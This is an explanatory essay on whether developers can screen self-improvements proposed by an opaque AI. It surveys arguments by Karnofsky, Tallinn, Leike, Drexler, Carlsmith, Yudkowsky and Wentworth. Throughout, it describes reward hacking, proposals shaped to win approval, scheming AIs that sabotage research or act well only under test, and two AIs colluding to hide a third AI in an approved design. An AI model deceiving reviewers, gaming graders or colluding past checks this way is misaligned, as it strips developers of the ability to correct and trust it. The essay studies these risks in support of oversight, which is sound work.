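# Whether human reviewers can screen unsafe self-improvements proposed by a black-box AI

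## The question and its first statements

The developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can ask it to suggest improvements to itself. It may suggest a faster piece of code, a batch of new training data or a different way of scoring its work, and the developers then choose which suggestions to adopt. A *self-improvement* is a change that an AI system suggests making to itself or to how its successor is made, and a *proposed change* is one such suggestion put before a reviewer. *Screening* means deciding whether to accept or reject a proposed change before anyone adopts it. The *acceptance gate* is the set of people, tests and programs that a change must get past.

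Having people screen an AI's proposed changes to itself resembles the code review that software teams already do. The dispute is over whether screening still works when nobody can explain how the AI arrives at its proposals. If an unsafe change can look as good as a safe one, reviewers who approve only what looks safe will still approve some unsafe changes. The question is practical because AI systems now write code for the companies that build them.

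### What makes an AI a black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. The term has two senses in AI. A model can be a black box to an outside auditor who can only send it questions over the internet and read its answers. It can also be a black box to its own developers, who can inspect its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, but cannot explain how those numbers produce its behaviour.

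To screen a proposed change, a developer can apply it to a copy of the system and compare the copy's behaviour before and after, but the auditor can do none of this. Since developers decide what to adopt, a *black-box AI* here means a system that its developers can run and test but whose behaviour they cannot explain, even if they hold its weights.

These systems are opaque because of how developers make them. A neural network begins as layers of random numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of these weights and passes the result on. Training compares the final output with the output the developers wanted, adjusts every weight slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever makes the network translate French or decline a request is spread across unlabelled weights, rather than written by a programmer as a line of code.

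*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) warns that systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences than well-understood ones. It also records the reply that drug development seems to involve a good deal of trial and error with little understanding of mechanism. The reply has some force. Not understanding the mechanism doesn't by itself make screening impossible, but reviewers must then rely on testing a change rather than reading it. However, a self-improving AI, unlike a drug, proposes its own successor. The reviewer cannot see why the system proposed the change, and cannot work out from the change alone what the altered network will do. A perfectly honest proposer would remove only the first difficulty.

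### Three proposed changes

Suppose that a company asks its language model how to improve the next version, and the model returns three proposals.

One possible self-improvement is a faster routine for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up much of the computing time in training. The reviewer sees a few hundred lines of code and a table of timings. She needs to know that the new routine gives the same products as the old one, up to a small rounding error, for every size and kind of matrix used in training, and that it does nothing else. Checking this may be laborious, but "correct" has a definition, and she can run the two routines side by side for as long as she likes.

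An AI might propose training its network on 50,000 new examples, each a question with a worked answer. The reviewer can open any of them, and each may be true, polite and well written. But she needs to know how the network will behave after training on all 50,000 together, including on questions that resemble none of them, and no single example contains that information.

The last is a new rule for grading answers in training. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a rule scores each one, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the new rule adds points when an answer cites a source. The rule is ten lines long, and the reviewer understands every line. But she needs to know what sort of answers a network will give after thousands of rounds of training toward a high score. Unless the rule checks that the sources exist, an invented citation gets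 as many points as a real one. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward is called *reward hacking*, and the ten lines don't list the ways a network might do it.

Of the three, the shorter ones thus tend to be harder to review. The consequences of the grading rule are perhaps the hardest to foresee, even though it is the easiest to read.

### Errors and where they come from

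An *unsafe change* is one that would make the resulting system pursue aims or behave in ways that its developers would reject if they knew. A change can be unsafe even if every line of it is correct, because the definition concerns the resulting system. A *false acceptance* is the acceptance of an unsafe change, and a *false rejection* is the rejection of a safe and useful one.

A gate that rejects every proposal never accepts an unsafe one, but it also blocks every useful one, so real gates trade false acceptances against false rejections. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 proposals are safe and useful and 10 are unsafe. The reviewers catch 8 of the unsafe proposals and wrongly reject 99, or a tenth, of the safe ones. They adopt 891 safe changes and 2 unsafe ones, so more than 99.7 per cent of what they adopt is safe. Whether that is a good record depends entirely on what the 2 unsafe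 changes do. The company can repair a slight drift in tone next month, but a change that makes the next model worse at reporting its own faults would also weaken the screening of every later proposal.

It also matters how the unsafe proposal came about. With the grading rule, the model may have made an honest mistake and overlooked invented citations, as a tired engineer might. Such mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's weak spots, so a second reader or a few more tests have a fair chance of finding them.

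Training may instead have shaped the proposal to win approval. If past training rewarded the model whenever reviewers accepted its suggestions, only the faults they noticed reduced its reward, so those faults became rarer. The remaining faults are therefore concentrated where reviewers do not look, even if the model does not intend this.

In the third case, the model deliberately deceives the reviewers. It has an aim that its developers would reject, and it proposes the rule because the rule serves that aim and because it expects the reviewers to misjudge it. Extra checks help less in this case, since the model can account for any checks it knows about. The ten lines of code might be the same in all three cases, and a reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell which case she is in.

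### The exchange of 2011

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute worked on "Friendly" AI, meaning a superhuman AI whose aims would be in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky doubted that this work would be useful, and the two continued to argue by email until 24 June. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the emails and an edited record of the call.

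Karnofsky asked by telephone why a powerful AI should act at all, when one could design it to calculate what would follow from various actions and report the result. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be free of harmful side effects, which becomes very hard to ensure once a system can inspect and rewrite its own source code. On 15 May he gave an example. Someone could attach a trivial "master" program to the question-answering AI that would ask it for code improvements and install them without anyone screening them.

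Karnofsky replied the same day with an analogy to Google Maps. The user gives a destination. The program returns a route, along with a picture of where the route leads, and the user can add conditions or ask for another. It does not drive the car unless somebody connects it to the car, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 18 May he sketched such a system, which the two men called GMAGI (for "Google Maps AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence), as a short program:

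1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome by how well it meets the request.
4. Report the action with the best score, with a display of its expected consequences.

He argued that only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this was the step that worried him, and later said that it hid all the potential problems.

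Tallinn raised self-improvement on 25 May by asking Karnofsky whether he agreed that the obvious way to make GMAGI more powerful was to ask it how to improve its own source code. Tallinn added that this would be the easiest gain for a developer with no concern for safety, and that groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to own the most powerful one.

"Maybe", Karnofsky answered on 26 May. He argued that a system might cure every disease and still be unable to find changes that it *knew* to be improvements in every domain, because human powers of prediction developed through millions of years of trial and error, which the machine would not have had. An owner would in any case want the cures, or the weapons, first. He listed what a greedy owner would do and put letting the system modify itself beyond recognition last. He thought it unrealistic that anyone could be confident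 enough that such an AI would be Friendly, even if people had designed and thoroughly checked the algorithm for making it so. This remark is about people checking the method for keeping the AI Friendly, and Karnofsky was not yet discussing reviewers who go through suggestions one at a time.

Tallinn had written that software teams are always looking for programming talent, and that he found it rather plausible that a team with a half-built AI would look for ways to use it on the project. On 21 June, Karnofsky largely agreed. He wrote that he would bet on teams using a budding AI wherever this was plainly safe. His first example was "asking it for ways to improve itself and considering them", as a driver considers a route from Google Maps. He thought it unlikely that they would give it an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world.

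The doubt expressed in May and the bet made in June seem compatible, since the first is about a system that has rewritten itself past recognition and the second is about suggestions that people consider before acting. They conflict once the suggestions accumulate. In *recursive self-improvement*, each improved system helps to make the next, so a long enough series of changes may also produce a system that nobody recognises, even if somebody considered each change. Karnofsky did not say when such consideration would stop being enough, or how a developer would know that a suggestion was clearly safe.

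On 22 June Tallinn set aside the "anatomy of AGI projects" as an auxiliary point, so that he could concentrate on whether GMAGI was likely to come first. Karnofsky replied that day by restating his position as a forecast about human caution: people do not connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that it is safe, and they would be unlikely to set an AI to improve itself if that were unsafe. The forecast is reasonable, but caution protects only those developers who can tell a safe improvement from an unsafe one. In their last emails, of 24 June, Tallinn gave less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, to a scenario in which GMAGI arrives first, has no side effects and never serves to build an AI of another kind. The two also disagreed about what divided them. Karnofsky attributed their differences more to philosophy and to intuitions about how people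 would use AI than to computer science. Tallinn answered that they had found a concrete disagreement, over the likelihood of GMAGI, and that it was enough to explain why they valued the institute's work differently. Karnofsky replied that GMAGI made up most of the AGI scenarios he could picture, but that he thought two other outcomes were more likely: narrower AI would overtake the institute's work first, or the whole framework would turn out to be wrong. By then they were no longer discussing what a reviewer can learn from a proposed change, which is at least partly a question of computer science.

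### The black-box objection and "tool AI"

In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong that was open by 29 August 2011, one commenter quoted Karnofsky's bet and wrote beneath it that the whole danger of a black-box scenario was surely that "humans may be unable to successfully screen unsafe improvements". The commenter phrased the objection as a one-sentence question and gave no argument for it. They treated the danger as common knowledge, which suggests that the idea was already in circulation, and there is no good reason to credit them with inventing it.

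A different comment in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* supplies part of the missing argument. An AI that produces complex designs has to do more than predict, because there are too many possible designs to go through and because people have to be able to understand the ones they read. Somebody must therefore specify what the system should optimise its output for. This is awkward for screening, because a developer who asks for proposals that reviewers can follow has made the reviewers' impression part of what the system optimises for.

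In 2012, Karnofsky developed his side of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and gave it a name, *Tool AI*. He defines an "agent" as a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then carries out that action. A "tool" makes the same calculation but summarises the result for the user, including the best action, what it would probably lead to, and which alternatives also scored well. Tool AI is an AI that runs in this second way. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and he thought that most or all modern software allowed this. A tool AI may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively, because it has no overarching goal that deception could serve. Of the sources of unsafe changes,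 he therefore allowed for honest mistakes and ruled out deliberate deception. He did not discuss proposals that training has shaped to win approval, which can also arise without an overarching goal.

Karnofsky wrote only briefly about self-improvement. He said developers could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yield a new tool. The safeguard was this limit, and he did not mention anyone there who would examine the changes between rounds. Elsewhere in the post, he did describe people reviewing an AI's proposals to collect more data. They would review the proposals at first, then drop particular steps of the review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended.

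He did not have general faith in checking, either. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had reviewed a formal argument for the safety of the institute's AI, and he still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched it on. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and he preferred tools because they leave room for experiment. His confidence in developers who consider an AI's suggestions therefore depends on their being able to try things out and notice when something goes wrong.

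*Tools versus agents*, a reply to the tool idea, questions whether an AI is safe just because it has no wants. A tool ranks plans by how well they would work, and nearly any plan works better with a very capable AI to oversee it. Plans that bring people back to the tool for more advice will therefore tend to rank high, even if the AI itself has no preferences. For self-improvements, the corresponding worry would be that the tool lists changes that look sound but leave the developers more dependent on the system at every step. Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had also published replies by September 2012.

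Karnofsky granted that some paths to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" emulation and augmentation of a human mind. He added that most such paths would also rule out the institute's Friendliness theory. A trained neural network is not an emulated mind, but it only partly fits his description of a tool. Developers can easily have it print its three proposals without executing any of them, which keeps advising separate from acting. But he also promised that a tool would give "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning", and a network whose developers cannot explain it gives no such view. It can produce an explanation along with the new grading rule, but the reviewer then has to judge the explanation too.

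## The case that developers can screen what an AI proposes

A reviewer who cannot see inside a model can still judge its output. Four arguments for screening start from this premise, and unlike Karnofsky's case for tool AI, they do not require the system's reasoning to be transparent. They are mostly about research, often *alignment* research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. They also bear on self-improvement, because a research conclusion becomes a proposed change once developers act on it in building the next model, though some of the arguments are weaker when applied this way.

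### Judging work and producing it

Jan Leike has built a research plan on the idea that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for AI systems far more capable than people. It planned to work out how to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use that researcher on the rest of the problem, which would work only if someone could tell good AI research from bad.

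Applied to self-improvement, the argument has two premises. The first is that judging whether a proposed change is sound is easier than coming up with it. The second is that where the judgement is too hard for people alone, an AI assistant can point to faults that they can confirm for themselves. The conclusion is that developers can screen improvements they would never have thought of.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike offers everyday evidence for the first premise. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play, and shoppers can choose between smartphones they could not build. Computer scientists generally believe that for some problems, such as very large sudokus, a computer can check an answer quickly but cannot find one quickly.

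He grants that cryptography provides exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. These exceptions matter here because in each one, whoever produces the work knows something the judge does not. A model hiding an unsafe effect in a proposed change would be in much the same position.

For the second premise, Leike imagines that a language model has written an entire code base. People are not good at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them. But if another model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the reviewer only has to try that input. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge well unaided. Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own, level-two tasks with an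 assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level-three tasks with an assistant from level two, and so on. Alignment research at level two would have no flaws that people could confirm once they were pointed out, and he agrees that reaching this level would get developers very far.

An assistant is most useful to the reviewer when a fault has a specific location. It can direct her to the line where a matrix routine rounds badly, or to a false answer among 50,000 training examples. If the problem is that training on the whole batch would make the network more flattering, no single example will show it, so she has to take the assistant's word or run an experiment.

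Leike acknowledges that assistants at higher levels do work people cannot check directly, so developers need to know when to trust them. A model may also be better than its developers at identifying which tasks they cannot check, and may behave differently on those. Leike wants to measure progress with randomised trials. A person or model inserts a subtle flaw into a real answer, and evaluators see either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant. In an early test on text summaries, people given model-written critiques found more flaws, although Leike described the effect as still rather subtle.

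Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also thinks that recognising good work is generally easier than producing it, but that how much easier depends on the field. He argues that the gap is most obvious in mathematics, and very large in physics and computer science even where nobody has stated the problem formally. In fields where everything rests on complicated judgements, he thinks evaluation is not much easier, and he puts alignment research somewhere in the middle. He thinks fooling reviewers is clearly easier than doing good work if they look only briefly, but he expects this to reverse quickly as the evaluation gets longer and brings in equally well-informed critics. Even so, he begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

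John Wentworth, among others, has objected that an AI has an incentive to make proposals that look good to people, including ones with fundamental flaws that people cannot find. Leike raises this objection himself and concedes that knowing which proposals people can evaluate is one of the core difficulties. But he adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, the field would be in trouble with or without AI, because nobody with a good idea could convince anyone else, and everyone would have to think of it independently.

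There is good evidence that people can judge some research, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge research from a black-box AI, because human authors' mistakes are mostly honest. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how it was produced. Someone reading a colleague's paper often has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so reviewers have to be correspondingly better at examining the work itself. Carlsmith also mentions that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

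### Refusing whatever is unclear

The reviewer only has to understand the proposals she accepts. She can turn down a change for any reason or none, and when she does, the company keeps a system whose behaviour it already knows. If she can tell whether she understands what a change would do, and enough of the useful changes are clear, she can make false acceptances very rare by refusing everything doubtful. Karnofsky seems to have had a similar idea in mind in 2011, when he bet that teams would use a budding AI wherever this was plainly safe.

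Under such a policy, only one of the three proposed changes, the matrix routine, has a good chance of approval. If its few hundred lines are too hard to follow, the reviewer can ask for a simpler version, give up some of the speed, and run it alongside the old one. She has to refuse the 50,000 training examples and the grading rule because she cannot foresee what either would do to the network. Asking for 500 examples with a narrower purpose would leave her with the same problem on a smaller scale. A reviewer who applied the policy to the text of a change rather than its effects would approve the grading rule first, because it is only ten lines long.

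Suppose that, of the 1,000 invented proposals from before, 400 are routines like the one for matrices and 600 are batches of data or grading rules. Two of the routines and 8 of the batches and rules are unsafe, and the other 990 proposals are safe and useful. The earlier reviewers adopted 891 safe changes and 2 unsafe ones. Stricter reviewers refuse all 600 batches and rules, and for simplicity their tests sort the 400 routines perfectly. They adopt nothing unsafe, but they adopt only 398 safe changes, and their false rejections rise from 99 to 592. They avoid 2 false acceptances by rejecting 493 more safe changes, or nearly 250 for each one avoided.

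The losses are also uneven, because the company keeps its faster code but gives up nearly every improvement to how its model behaves, including the ones that would have made the model more honest.

Leike argues that letting bad alignment proposals through matters much more than missing good ones, since developers can make up for the missed ones by using more computing power to generate further proposals. In the invented example, a company that wanted 891 safe routines could get them from about 2,240 proposals instead of 1,000. But developers won't get an acceptable grading rule from further proposals if the reviewers reject them all. Leike also thinks unassisted reviewers will probably accept some bad alignment proposals, though he does not rule out that they could avoid accepting any from the first systems that do useful alignment research. He is more hopeful about reviewers who have AI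 assistance.

I think the argument's weak point is lower down.

The policy protects the developers only if the reviewer notices when she does not understand a change. The grading rule is dangerous because it feels clear, and she has no reason to refuse it if she does not suspect a fault.

### Small steps that developers can undo

Reviewers don't have to catch every unsafe change on the first look if developers can reverse a mistaken approval. Developers can do this if changes arrive one at a time, small-scale trials reveal the bad ones, and there is time to restore the earlier version before a bad change does serious harm.

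Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes in detail a form of AI development in which these conditions might hold. He argues against imagining advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing networks, tuning training and testing the results, which developers can inspect and automate piece by piece. Recursive improvement then happens across the whole research process, as it does among human researchers today, and no system needs to modify itself. Drexler calls the outcome *comprehensive AI services* and writes that "stable systems build stable systems". For example, a development tool might produce a program that only translates, and developers can test that program at length before anyone depends on it.

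He accepts that the parts may be black boxes. Developers can still limit what information a part receives, what it can remember and how much computing power it has, and they can watch which other services it uses. A system for organising food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but using services for making neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Developers can also get competing proposals from independent systems, and use other systems to look for faults in them.

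All this suits the matrix routine, which has a defined job, better than the grading rule, which alters weights throughout a network. It also suits a translation program better than the general-purpose language models that companies have built since, in which one network translates, writes code and gives advice. As Carlsmith observes, the usual training on internet text exposes such models to human psychology, game theory and computer security. This makes it harder to limit what they know.

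Drexler does not expect people to read every change. He distinguishes taking part in the research from guiding it (setting goals and assessing results) and from monitoring it for signs of danger. People can guide and monitor the research without slowing it down, and he thinks basic research needs very little human intervention because its products need not act on the world directly. This is a reasonable defence of human oversight but a weaker defence of screening, because an unsafe training method may do no harm on its own yet shape every system that developers build with it before a monitor notices anything. Drexler also warns that combinations of stable parts could behave in unexpected ways, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

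Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has defended a version of this case in which much of the caution comes from the AI. He doubts that developers will give a system a routine for rewriting its own code at will. He expects them to build a system that can learn general tasks, which could include improving itself with very high confidence that each change will work. Such a system would account for the risk that a change might damage its ability to fix later mistakes, and would test the change on an isolated copy first. Developers could likewise adopt only changes that they have tested and have very high confidence in. Shah thinks he could reliably make a better human if he had a tool he understood reasonably well and could test changes before committing to them.

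Critics raised two objections to Shah's view. The first is that two faults in a system may cancel each other out, so that fixing only one makes matters worse. Shah replied that anyone careful would notice at once and either restore the old version or find the other fault. The second is that each change may seem worth making even though a policy of making changes at that level of confidence ends in disaster. Shah answered that his critics were imagining an AI much less sensible than people are. He may be right about the AI's competence. But a careful AI with aims of its own would take care to protect them, and developers who cannot explain how it works may be unable to tell whether it is being careful on their behalf or its own.

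Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is also about what developers can learn from failure. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, roughly the first time a failure would be irreversible, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

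Developers can easily restore the old weights if they kept a copy, but it is harder to undo what the changed model did in the meantime. They first have to trace the fault to the change that caused it. They may then also have to discard any training data the model wrote for its successor and any later changes that build on the bad one.

### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith argues for the more limited conclusion that developers can start by automating the AI safety research they can check, then use the results to check more. Much safety research produces predictions that experiments can test, or claims that people can check with mathematics and logic. People have a good record of judging such research, and it can also yield better ways of judging everything else.

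The argument rests on a rough classification of research by how people judge its quality. In "number go up" research, they look at a measure, such as how well a model predicts text or how often it engages in reward hacking. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments help answer them. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. The argument's examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

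A theory can be highly abstract without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists think about space and time, but it made testable predictions. Research can also move from one class to another. Early writing on whether an AI might deceive its developers during training was largely theoretical, but some of its claims became testable as models grew more capable.

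Carlsmith is hopeful about normal science because physics, biology and similar fields have made clear progress, with wide agreement among experts. Fields struggle more when experiments are hard to run. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for example, and economists often have to rely on existing data. Researchers who study a neural network are unusually well placed, since they can read and alter every part of it directly. Carlsmith also argues that companies have an economic reason to put effort into learning to tell good work from bad, since they will need to do so if they want AI to do biology or build more capable AI. He gives this argument limited weight because mistakes in those fields may matter less and the methods may arrive too late to help with alignment.

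He concedes that humans have a "pretty weak" record of evaluating conceptual research, with widespread and persistent disagreements. Some alignment research is conceptual, including overall strategies, descriptions of how an AI might become dangerous, and *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. He assumes that reaching safe superintelligence will require more conceptual research. He is only cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI researcher as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

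Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will narrow the gap. AI researchers could run many trials of scalable oversight, study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks they cannot, and investigate what happens inside networks. He leaves open how much this would help. A large team with no training in physics could probably not evaluate new work in string theory, even if the job were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the points at issue. Experts might be in the same position with research far beyond their own. He replies that developers first need to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier.

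This classification separates the three proposals further. The reviewer can learn most of what she needs to know about the matrix routine from two numbers, its speed and its rounding error. The training examples require normal science, which here means training a copy, testing it, and working out what the results mean. Experiments can also show whether the grading rule produces invented citations, but not whether it captures what the company ought to want from an answer. For both the training examples and the grading rule, she must at some point decide that she has tested enough. That decision is a small safety case, and Carlsmith grants that safety cases are partly conceptual even when all their evidence comes from experiments.

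### What the arguments assume

All four arguments are much stronger if the AI is not trying to defeat the reviewer. Carlsmith considers evaluation first without *scheming*, by which he means an AI working against its developers in pursuit of power, and then with it. A scheming AI could sabotage its research, hold back its best work, or behave well in tests to mislead the developers about how it will behave elsewhere. The good record of the sciences is less reassuring here, because scientists have seldom had to guard against brilliant colleagues who wanted to mislead them. Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have led physicists to accept false theories if they were watching for it. He expects people's intuitions to differ, but thinks that experiments and proofs leave a saboteur fewer options than verbal argument does. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming.

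An AI without any such plan may still learn to make its proposals persuasive. Drexler suggests a way to avoid this. Let *p* be the probability that developers adopt a piece of advice, *V* the value of the outcome if they do, and *W* the value if they do not. An adviser that training rewards for results will try to raise

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Whenever *V* is greater than *W*, the adviser can gain reward by raising *p*, that is, by being more persuasive. An adviser rewarded in training for *V* alone gains nothing from persuasion, because *V* is the value of the outcome once the developers have adopted the advice. The algebra is sound, but somebody still has to estimate *V*. If reviewers base the estimate on their impressions of the proposal, a persuasive proposal raises it, and the adviser again has an incentive to persuade. Drexler also expects competition to favour AI systems whose advice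 is appealing rather than good.

The arguments also assume that developers will see signs of an unsafe change in the proposal, in an assistant's critique, or in a trial. More time and better assistants help developers catch faults that leave such signs, but not faults that appear only in circumstances nobody has thought to test.

Finally, developers need people to review the proposals, and those people must be free to reject them. Christiano's long evaluations take time, and the strict policy in the invented example rejects more than half of the useful changes. Carlsmith regards shortages of time, staff and computing power as extremely serious risks, and says he has no especially clever answer to them. Tallinn raised the problem of competitive pressure between groups in 2011. A company that spends a week reviewing each change will be under strain if its AI proposes a hundred a day and its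 competitor adopts such changes the same day.

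## The case that developers cannot rely on their own screening

Most critics of screening argue that developers would approve some unsafe changes even if they read each one carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2012, in his reply to Karnofsky on tool AI.

### Answers that people must take on faith

Karnofsky's sketch of GMAGI ended with a step that reports the best action and displays its expected consequences. Yudkowsky thought this step was much harder than it appeared. Deep Blue, the chess computer, can tell a player that he will lose unless he moves a pawn. If the player asks why, the only full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences with a score at the end of each. Yudkowsky also imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer. People cannot work out for themselves whether the protein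 will even fold into the predicted shape.

Yudkowsky wrote that after a dozen answers like this, the users will tell the system to offer only plans they can understand. The strict reviewer does much the same when she rejects a matrix routine and asks for a simpler one. But someone has to define "understandable" as a quantity the system can increase, and Yudkowsky found problems with each of the obvious choices. A system that scores its answers by their outcomes may tell the user something false if acting on it leads to an outcome the system counts as good. One that scores them by the user's happiness may persuade the user to take drugs.

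Scoring answers by the accuracy of the user's beliefs can still reward a harmful answer, although it sounds safer. In a counterexample Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will soon die whatever he does. In despair, he kills himself. The answer scores well because the prediction was correct, and it meets the literal request because his death ends the disease at no cost.

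This goes wrong because the patient's belief changes the outcome, but that isn't true of every proposal. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a matrix routine doesn't change the products it computes. Developers could reward a system for giving the reviewer accurate beliefs about the routine, because they can compare those beliefs with its measured speed and rounding error. To do the same for the grading rule, they would first have to train a network on it and find out how the network behaves in every way that matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the reviewer's opinion.

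The protein example is weaker than it looks, because people can test the system's claims without following its reasoning. A laboratory can make the protein, determine its shape by X-ray crystallography, and see whether it kills tumour cells in a dish. Animal studies and clinical trials can follow. These experiments would settle those claims, but they would reveal much less about effects nobody thought to look for, such as a different disease twenty years later. Somebody also has to make the protein before anyone knows what it does.

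Developers can test a proposed change by applying it to a copy of the system, much as researchers test a drug in a clinical trial. This test is less reliable than a drug trial because the copy, unlike a drug, may be able to tell that it is being tested.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but had not got very far in stating it precisely. He did not claim that human approval is worthless, but he doubted Karnofsky's forecast that software would naturally go on making suggestions. Most programs act without consulting anyone, as when a car adjusts its own fuel mixture or trading software places its own orders, because getting human advice is usually too burdensome or adds too little.

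### What people can foresee by reading

Yudkowsky generalized the claim in 2022, in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) published in edited form as *AGI Ruin*. He argues that people cannot inspect a highly capable AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good. Such a system searches among options that people never consider, and the effects of its proposals depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. If a plan was worth asking for, it relies on something that the AI has worked out and people have not, so they cannot trace its results from what they already know. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

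He gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for one could not have told from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they had not discovered.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about reading a proposal but less so about testing one, since people who cannot predict what a design will do could still build it and observe the result. The argument also sets a high standard, because a reviewer only has to rule out unacceptable consequences, not foresee every one. Yudkowsky would answer that some outputs cannot be tested. He is thinking mainly of *pivotal acts*, single interventions large enough to save the world from dangerous AI, and he holds that people cannot check any plan for one well enough to make an untrustworthy AI's help safe. A matrix routine, by contrast, can be tested before it is used.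 A new training method for a company's most capable model falls in between, because developers can try it on a small model first but have to guess how far the result carries over.

Trials are also less useful if the AI being tested understands its situation. According to MIRI's version of the essay, such an AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about whether it understands its situation. This objection applies only to deliberate deception.

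Yudkowsky extends the worry to Leike's AI assistants. He imagines an AI that secretly wants to make staples and designs some very small machines, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the design. The designer could hide in its plans the code for a third AI that would divide the universe between the two of them. A sufficiently capable checker would see the offer and approve the design, and the people in charge would not notice. The story requires two deceptive systems, both far more capable than people, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that is merely good at finding bugs. But it does show a limit of relying on assistants, because a reviewer can confirm a fault that an assistant reports but has to trust the assistant when it reports none.

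### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

Leike and Christiano both start from the idea that judging work is usually easier than producing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people believe this because they have looked at a biased sample of problems. Leike's example of large sudokus belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth argues that experience with such problems supports only the weaker claim that solutions are easier to check than to produce when checking is easy.

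He gives a problem for which checking an answer is harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program someone else has written, whether it will stop.

A critic replied in the comments that a reviewer does not need such a procedure. If she asks for a program that stops and gets one she cannot understand, she can reject it and ask for another. This is the strict policy again, and Wentworth's answer is that an adversary would look for programs she wrongly thinks she understands. She has to be right about every program she might receive, because the adversary only needs to find one that gets through.

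Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but Wentworth attributed this to reviewers not being expected to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, he thought, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic replied that under those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. Wentworth made the same argument about fraud, saying it is easier to catch than to commit only if investigators are allowed to miss some of it. The critic agreed, but said that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

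That may be enough for delegation, but it is not obviously enough for screening. In the invented example, the reviewers caught 8 of the 10 unsafe changes. This showed them that their AI proposes unsafe changes, and if they stopped to investigate, the other 2 might do no harm. If they carried on, they would be running a system with 2 unsafe changes in it.

The critic's position is stronger on software security. He agreed that finding a hidden weakness in code can be extremely hard, since the defender has to search everywhere for something the attacker needs to hide in only one place. But confirming a weakness that somebody else has found is usually easy. After looking at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, he thought lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He asked for an example of a weakness that was hard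 to confirm. Wentworth replied that nobody would notice such examples even if they were common, so their absence was very weak evidence. The critic suggested looking for weaknesses that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and noted that anyone who doubts a reported weakness can watch somebody use it to break in.

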